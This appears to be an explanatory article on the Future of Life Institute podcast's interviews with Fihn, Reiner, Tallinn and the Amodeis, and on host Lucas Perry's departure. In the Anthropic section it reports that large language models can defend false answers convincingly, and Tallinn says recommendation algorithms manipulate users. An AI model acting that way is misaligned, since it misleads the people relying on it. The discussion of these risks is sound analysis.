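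Lentzos's first priority was to strengthen the treaties, above all the Biological Weapons Convention, which she thought needed more money and attention from senior politicians. Foege and Javorsky also wanted more international cooperation. Foege suggested giving 10% of the first American Covid vaccines to the global programme, and said the Cold War rivals had worked together on smallpox because both saw it as a shared risk, like an alien invasion. Arms control is harder because a country might gain by secretly keeping a weapon, whereas neither side gained by keeping smallpox in circulation. As of 2026, the convention still has no inspectorate to check for hidden weapons.

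### Beatrice Fihn and the case for abolition

Lentzos now coordinates the non-governmental organisations that follow the convention, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *When biology becomes a threat to us all* (2026), Beatrice Fihn's interview with her. In January 2021 Fihn was executive director of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which had won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on a treaty to ban them. Ariel Conn had interviewed Fihn for the Future of Life Institute before negotiations on the treaty began. Perry's interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Beatrice Fihn on the Total Elimination of Nuclear Weapons* (2021), came out on 22 January, the day the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. As of 2026, none of the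 nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

Fihn mainly argued that if countries keep nuclear weapons forever, someone will eventually use them, because the risk of nuclear war rises and falls but is never zero. At a steady 1% a year, the chance of at least one use in a century is 63%. The argument holds only if the risk doesn't keep shrinking towards zero, and Fihn saw no sign of that. FLI lists more than 30 occasions when nuclear war nearly began by accident. Fihn expected newer technology to make warning systems more complicated, with faults that nobody would think to test for. Even one explosion would overwhelm the emergency services, and people in countries without nuclear weapons, such as Switzerland, where she lived, would suffer from decisions they had no say in.

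Perry agreed with Fihn about most of the immediate steps. He wanted the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, take its missiles off hair-trigger alert and retire the land-based ones. He thought a few hundred warheads on submarines and bombers would still deter an attack, so he couldn't see why anyone objected. Fihn said the objection was that each step makes the threat less frightening and that a slower response gives an enemy more room for provocation. Allies such as Japan and Poland had resisted when President Obama considered a no-first-use policy. She supported these measures but didn't expect governments to adopt them while they still believed nuclear weapons kept them safe.

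Perry and Fihn disagreed about giving up the last few hundred nuclear weapons. Perry compared two nuclear powers to people standing in separate rooms full of gasoline, each holding a Molotov cocktail. If one puts his down, the other can still throw. Citing the Second World War, he said he didn't know how to restrain a future Hitler without nuclear weapons. Fihn replied that leaders of that kind already control the weapons. She was speaking in the last days of Donald Trump's first term, when Trump could have ordered a launch on his own authority. Perry asked whether Switzerland wouldn't want a bomb if the United States turned fascist. Fihn said the Swiss would regret having let the Americans keep their bombs for so long.

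Deterrence also depends on the other side behaving rationally. Perry wanted nuclear weapons as protection against leaders who might not care what happened to their own people, but the threat of retaliation is least likely to stop those leaders.

Fihn expected nuclear weapons to lose their prestige until keeping them seemed shameful and a waste of money, as had happened with chemical weapons. She didn't imagine all nine nuclear governments agreeing together to give them up. She said Margaret Thatcher had once argued that Britain might need a chemical deterrent. Perry thought chemical weapons were easier to give up because ordinary weapons could do the same job. Fihn answered that people had simply decided to believe this, and could decide the same about nuclear weapons. She compared the treaty to a ban on smoking indoors, which doesn't force anyone to quit but makes smokers go outside. Campaigners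 could also use it to press banks and pension funds to stop investing in the manufacturers. Fihn and Perry barely discussed this, although Perry had once worked on a divestment campaign.

Fihn's best evidence was that South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons and that Sweden, Switzerland and Brazil had dropped their programmes. These examples show that a state can feel secure without nuclear weapons even while others have them, but they leave open how the United States and Russia could both disarm when either might hide a few warheads, a question Fihn never quite answered. Perry ended up torn, saying he wanted to live in a world without nuclear weapons but perhaps needed "to be exorcised of the view" that they were still necessary.

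### The Philip Reiner interview

Gus Docker, not Perry, hosted FLI's episode on nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders manage and authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022) came out on 6 October, about seven months after Perry left. Docker introduces himself at the start as "the new host", and Reiner's organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, also names Docker as host in its own *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*.

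Reiner, a former White House and Pentagon official, described an American system with more than 200 subsystems, so complicated that even its commander had admitted not fully understanding it. Decades ago, a national security adviser said he would have three minutes to make sense of a warning and the president four to act on it, and Reiner thought the time pressure had only increased. The hotlines between nuclear powers connect only two countries at a time, so Russia, France and NATO couldn't all talk at once in a crisis over Ukraine. His institute was building CATALINK, a secure text-messaging system that the leaders of all the nuclear powers could use.

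## Jaan Tallinn, Anthropic's founders and Perry's departure, 2021 to 2022

On 21 April 2021, three months after the Fihn interview, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released Perry's interview with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped to build Skype. Tallinn founded FLI in 2014 with Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna, according to the EA Forum's reference page *Future of Life Institute*. Perry told listeners in his introduction that Tallinn was a co-founder.

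### Intelligence and coordination

The "civilizational pitfalls" in the episode's title are the ways humanity keeps getting itself into trouble. Perry began by asking what people most needed to improve, and Tallinn said he wished they were more intelligent. He thinks humanity is only just clever enough to build a superintelligence, because a slightly less clever species couldn't do it and a much cleverer one would probably have done it already. An AI that isn't aligned with human values is probably easier to build than one that is, so a species that can barely manage the task will tend to build the wrong kind. Tallinn wanted a larger margin of error, so that more could go wrong before the whole system failed, and he thought technologies that make people smarter might provide it.

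Perry didn't raise the problem that cleverer people might also build superintelligence sooner. If they did, their extra intelligence would help only if they put more of it into safety than into AI itself.

Tallinn's other main concern was coordination. People join races because others have joined, and then can't get out. He credited the United Nations with helping to save the ozone layer, but most international bodies are older than the internet, and he wanted to know what newer technology could add. His main hope was blockchains, shared records that let the whole world agree on a piece of data without trusting anyone to look after it. He didn't explain how they would stop an arms race. Even if countries recorded their promises on a blockchain, someone would still have to inspect their laboratories to check that they were keeping them.

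Elon Musk had said that his company Neuralink, which makes brain implants, would help people keep up with AI by widening the channel between brains and computers. Perry explained the reasoning behind this, which is that people can take in a lot through their eyes and ears but can express themselves only as fast as they can talk or type. Tallinn agreed that the channel is narrow but considered the speed of thinking far more important. He estimated that people think between a million and a billion times more slowly than an AI. Even at the lower figure, an AI would get through a year of human thinking in about half a minute. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson's joke that widening the channel is like making horses competitive with cars by using stronger ropes.

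Tallinn thought people could compete only by copying their minds into computers and running them faster. Perry suggested a safer order, in which smarter humans build an aligned AI, the AI helps them upload their minds, and the uploaded people check the AI again. Tallinn liked this but doubted that uploading would come first. He expected developers to reach advanced AI by training "black boxes", systems whose workings they don't understand. People doing that work had told him that adding computing power was still producing steady gains. He therefore thought humanity's remaining time should be counted in computer clock cycles rather than years, because faster hardware uses it up sooner.

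### The three largest risks

Tallinn ranked AI first, synthetic biology second and "unknown unknowns" third. He considered how important each problem was, how easy it would be to make progress on it, and how few people were working on it. He also put AI first because an aligned AI could help people deal with the other dangers, while eliminating engineered disease would still leave people with AI to deal with. He thought AI could cause an existential catastrophe within 10 to 50 years, but that climate change probably wouldn't in the next 50.

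He put synthetic biology second because the work was already under way and because someone designing a pathogen could aim to wipe out a species, which nothing in evolution does. He admitted that he knew much less about biology than about computers, but said he hadn't heard a strong argument that such a pathogen was impossible. This leaves sceptics to prove that it can't be made. Thorstad's criticism of Ord applies here too, since the argument lacks evidence that anyone could make one.

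Tallinn gave third place to dangers nobody has thought of yet. AI and synthetic biology both became risks within the last century, so he thought another could appear in the next hundred years. He thought humanity had already been lucky twice with nuclear weapons, because they are hard to build and one bomb can't destroy the planet. Before the first test, Manhattan Project scientists had to calculate whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Tallinn recalled that they found a safety margin of about three, and that weapons scientists later got an important calculation about thermonuclear yields wrong.

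Perry questioned whether this was luck. If a devastating technology were easy to make, he said, some species might have evolved it already. Tallinn replied that radio and firearms never evolved because evolution works in small steps and can't plan ahead. Perry then suggested that technologies are like fruit on a tree, with the more powerful ones higher up and harder to reach. Tallinn thought the height depended on what people had already invented. Nobody could have built a quantum computer 200 years ago, and now it is barely possible. "The tree is getting shorter," Perry said. This line of questioning was his most productive challenge of the interview, because it made Tallinn explain why past difficulty is a poor guide to future safety.

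Perry also asked why nuclear war wasn't in the top three, given that competition over new technologies could make it more likely. Tallinn said such secondary effects were hard to model. He thought it plausible that between a thousand and a few million people would survive a nuclear winter, enough to rebuild civilisation. He deferred to Ord on the probability, recalling a figure of 1% or less. Ord's estimate is one in 1,000. Perry didn't remember it either, though he had interviewed Ord about the book a year earlier.

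Tallinn and Perry both hoped that Covid would teach governments to prepare. Tallinn called it a "minimum viable global catastrophe", meaning one just bad enough to change people's behaviour, but Perry worried that it hadn't been bad enough.

### Handing decisions to machines

Tallinn suggested saying "automated decision-making" instead of "AI", which makes adopting AI a kind of delegation. Managers are sometimes disappointed with the results when they delegate, and Tallinn thought some of the ways they learn to avoid this might carry over to machines. But unlike an employee, an AI keeps becoming more competent and isn't human. Even aliens would probably have evolved eyes, he said, while an AI doesn't share our evolutionary history and by default doesn't care what happens to anyone.

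Perry asked whether this covered systems that only answer questions. Tallinn said it did, because choosing which answer to put first is still a decision. He thought systems that don't pursue goals of their own were safer, and he particularly liked the idea of AI with knowledge of chemistry or microbiology but no model of human beings. He said commercial pressure worked against this, citing Facebook, whose algorithms he described as existing to manipulate its users.

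Companies delegate to machines for the same reason they hire people, to get more done before their competitors do. Tallinn feared that this would eventually produce organisations in which no humans make decisions. Automated trading is already too fast for people to follow. Large companies harm outsiders now, but people still make the main decisions and may hesitate to do something terrible.

Perry wondered whether public shame could restrain AI companies as it had oil companies, perhaps with labels for algorithms that had passed a test of their effect on people's wellbeing. Tallinn preferred to work from the inside, by befriending researchers in different countries. He said they were often more worried than their bosses, and he hoped that cooperation between them would spread to institutions. FLI's public campaigns from 2023 relied much more on outside pressure.

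Their clearest disagreement was about life extension. Tallinn wanted AI companies to work on curing disease. Perry said this made him "really nervous", since people in power would probably get life extension first and might never step down. Tallinn accepted that a permanent world dictatorship would be an existential risk. But he asked whether a society without ageing would choose to kill everybody at 80, and he doubted that today's lifespan happened to be the best one. Perry conceded that older people might remember past catastrophes, and moved on.

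### Tallinn's investments and donations

Tallinn gave most of his donations to people working on AI safety, but he also invested in companies building AI, including DeepMind before Google bought it. He joked that he invested so he could "hang around in their kitchens" and talk about the dangers, and said he had literally done so.

For larger investments, Tallinn argued that a promising company will find money whether or not he invests, so the effect of his investing depends on whose money his replaces. Venture capital firms manage other people's savings and have a legal duty to seek profits for them. An angel investor, who invests their own money, is free to lose it. If the founders refuse a military contract, Tallinn can support them, while a fund manager who did the same could be sued.

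Perry asked what an angel investor was and restated the argument accurately, but he didn't test it. The claim that a company would have found the money anyway is weaker when an early investor has a good reputation, because that investor's support can attract others. Friendly shareholders also help only if the founders already want to hold back. Perry could have asked for a case in which Tallinn's stake had changed what a company did. The Future of Life Institute's outline shows nearly ten minutes on the subject, so he had time. Perry was willing to argue with Tallinn about evolution and ageing, but he was much gentler about money, the subject on which it was most awkward to be interviewing a co-founder of the institute.

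Tallinn also described how the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives, divides its grants. Several advisers rate every applicant by estimating how much good each additional sum would do. They argue about the ratings and may still disagree at the end. The donors read the arguments and rate the advisers. Software then simulates spending the money about a thousand dollars at a time. It assigns each amount to the adviser the donor values most at that point, then to that adviser's best remaining applicant. The advisers don't know how much money they will control, so their ratings have to make sense for small and large budgets.

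Tallinn had recently become keen on paying nonprofits to write software that no company would produce, because he could measure how useful it was. It is much harder to know what would have happened without a research grant. Perry objected that some things that are hard to measure are very important. Tallinn agreed and said he would keep funding them as well.

### Anthropic's plan in March 2022

Perry returned to the problem of profit-seeking investors less than a year later, with two founders who had tried to address it through their company's legal structure. The Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) came out on 4 March and is the last episode Perry hosted. The Amodeis, who are sister and brother, had left OpenAI with five colleagues at the beginning of 2021 to start Anthropic, with Daniela as president and Dario as chief executive. By the time of the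 interview, the company had about 35 staff.

They called their plan a "focused research bet". Anthropic would train large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, and do safety research on the models themselves. Dario thought the argument that AI might threaten humanity was plausible, but he saw limited value in discussing it in the abstract. Models were already unpredictable and hard to control, so researchers could use them to study later problems.

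The models had to be large because some behaviour appears only at a certain size. A model's average error in predicting words falls smoothly as it grows, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Dario said that a model with five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got the sum right 70 or 80% of the time. New faults also appear with size. Daniela said that a small model asked the same question repeatedly might ramble, but a larger one could defend a false answer convincingly. Neither of them thought it intended to deceive. Dario explained that a model never trained on the name of the mayor of Paris will still produce a name that sounds French, because its training rewards plausible text rather than truth.

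Anthropic was also trying to work out what happens inside the models. In small ones, its researchers had found a two-part mechanism they named an "induction head". When the model reaches a word that appeared earlier in the text, one part finds the earlier passage and the other makes the model more likely to predict the word that came next there. If "Mary had a little lamb" appears once, the mechanism helps the model complete it the second time. Dario said this didn't explain everything models do, but the same pattern turned up in large models too.

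He didn't expect any single safety method to be enough. If two unrelated methods each catch 90% of a model's bad behaviour, only 1% gets past both. But if both miss the same cases, 10% still gets through, which is why Anthropic wanted several approaches that had little in common.

Perry asked how the company fitted into the race to build more powerful AI. Dario said Anthropic needed models reasonably close to the best but shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than its competitors'.

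Perry's best technical question was why developers couldn't keep enlarging the models until they reached general intelligence. Dario thought this was possible but unlikely. He said most of what people write about chess online comes from amateurs, so a model that imitated it perfectly wouldn't beat the champion. Training a model to predict words also gives every word equal weight, though two or three sentences may decide whether a ten-page document is any good. He expected developers to add other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for doing a task well, and then scale those up. Perry asked whether even an amateur-level AI programmer could start improving itself. Dario said the process might eventually lead to that, but nobody could do it yet.

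### Profit and windfalls

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Daniela, who noted that she wasn't a lawyer, said shareholders couldn't successfully sue it for putting that purpose ahead of their returns. For example, if Anthropic built a model it considered unsafe, it could delay the release to do more research, even if selling the model would make money. Dario thought the structure mattered at least as much as a way of telling investors and staff what to expect.

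This only partly answers Tallinn's worry about venture capital. By Daniela's account, the law protects managers who choose safety over profit but doesn't require them to, and she said it otherwise had little effect on product decisions. She also said Anthropic had been lucky to find investors who liked the arrangement. People who buy shares on a stock market may be less patient, and FLI's newsletter of 5 November 2026 had the headline "What Anthropic's IPO reveals".

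Perry then asked what Anthropic would do with the enormous profits that powerful AI might bring. Dario doubted that one company would receive them all, and saw their distribution as a problem for society. He said Anthropic was working on its own programmes but had nothing to announce, and added that AI was already raising serious concerns about bias, fairness and the concentration of power. Perry called this "excellently put" and asked for more examples. He didn't ask whether Anthropic would adopt the Windfall Clause, a specific commitment that a company could make in advance, although he had devoted an episode to it two years earlier.

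The last part of the conversation was partly a recruitment appeal. Perry asked which jobs were open at Anthropic, what working there was like and why the company hired people from outside machine learning. These questions were useful to listeners who wanted to join, but they took up about nine minutes, slightly longer than the discussion of the race.

### Perry's departure

By then Perry had already told listeners twice that he was leaving. He first announced this on 26 January, in his introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), saying he had decided "after a lot of consideration". He planned to start a new podcast about wisdom, philosophy, science and technology, which would still cover existential risk and AI alignment. He also promised three more FLI episodes, including a farewell.

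FLI began publicly looking for a replacement on 8 February, when it advertised in *Special Newsletter* for a "Podcast Host and Director" to improve the show and enlarge its audience (Jones, 2022). According to the advertisement, each episode reached between 6,000 and 9,000 people, and FLI released about two a month. FLI didn't separate audio from video or explain how it counted, but the figure suggests a modest, specialised audience for a show with such well-known guests.

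Perry repeated his news the next day in the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The contest asked teams to invent a good world set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AI that could match people at every task. Entrants had to supply a year-by-year timeline as well as stories and art, so they couldn't simply assume everything had gone well. Aguirre thought people had spent plenty of effort imagining disasters and too little deciding what they wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced twenty finalists.

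On 18 February, Jones (2022) wished Perry well in *FLI February 2022 Newsletter* and wrote that he would be "moving on from FLI very soon", so he was leaving the organisation as well as the podcast. Perry repeated the news at the start of the Anthropic episode. In its March newsletter, FLI called that episode the last by its "long-time Podcast Host". Only two of the three promised episodes had appeared, and the farewell seems never to have come out. In these announcements, neither Perry nor FLI gave a reason for his departure or the date of his last day.

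The podcast then stopped for seven months. *FLI April 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) recommended an appearance by Aguirre and Yelizarova on another organisation's podcast and a new daily news podcast from Tegmark's team, but mentioned neither Perry nor FLI's own show. Gus Docker's first episode, the interview with Philip Reiner, came out on 6 October.

FLI announced the relaunch on 11 November 2022 in its *FLI October 2022 Newsletter*, under the heading "The FLI Podcast is back!", without naming the old host or the new one. The newsletter also recommended FLI's interview with Filippa Lentzos as recent, although Perry had recorded it more than a year earlier.

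Docker, who studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen, has the title that FLI advertised, host and director. He soon released episodes much more often than Perry had. According to the Future of Life Institute feed, nine came out between 8 December 2022 and 2 February 2023, one every seven days. They had only four guests, because Anders Sandberg and Connor Leahy each appeared in three and Sean Ekins in two. New guests therefore appeared at about the same rate as under Perry, roughly two a month.
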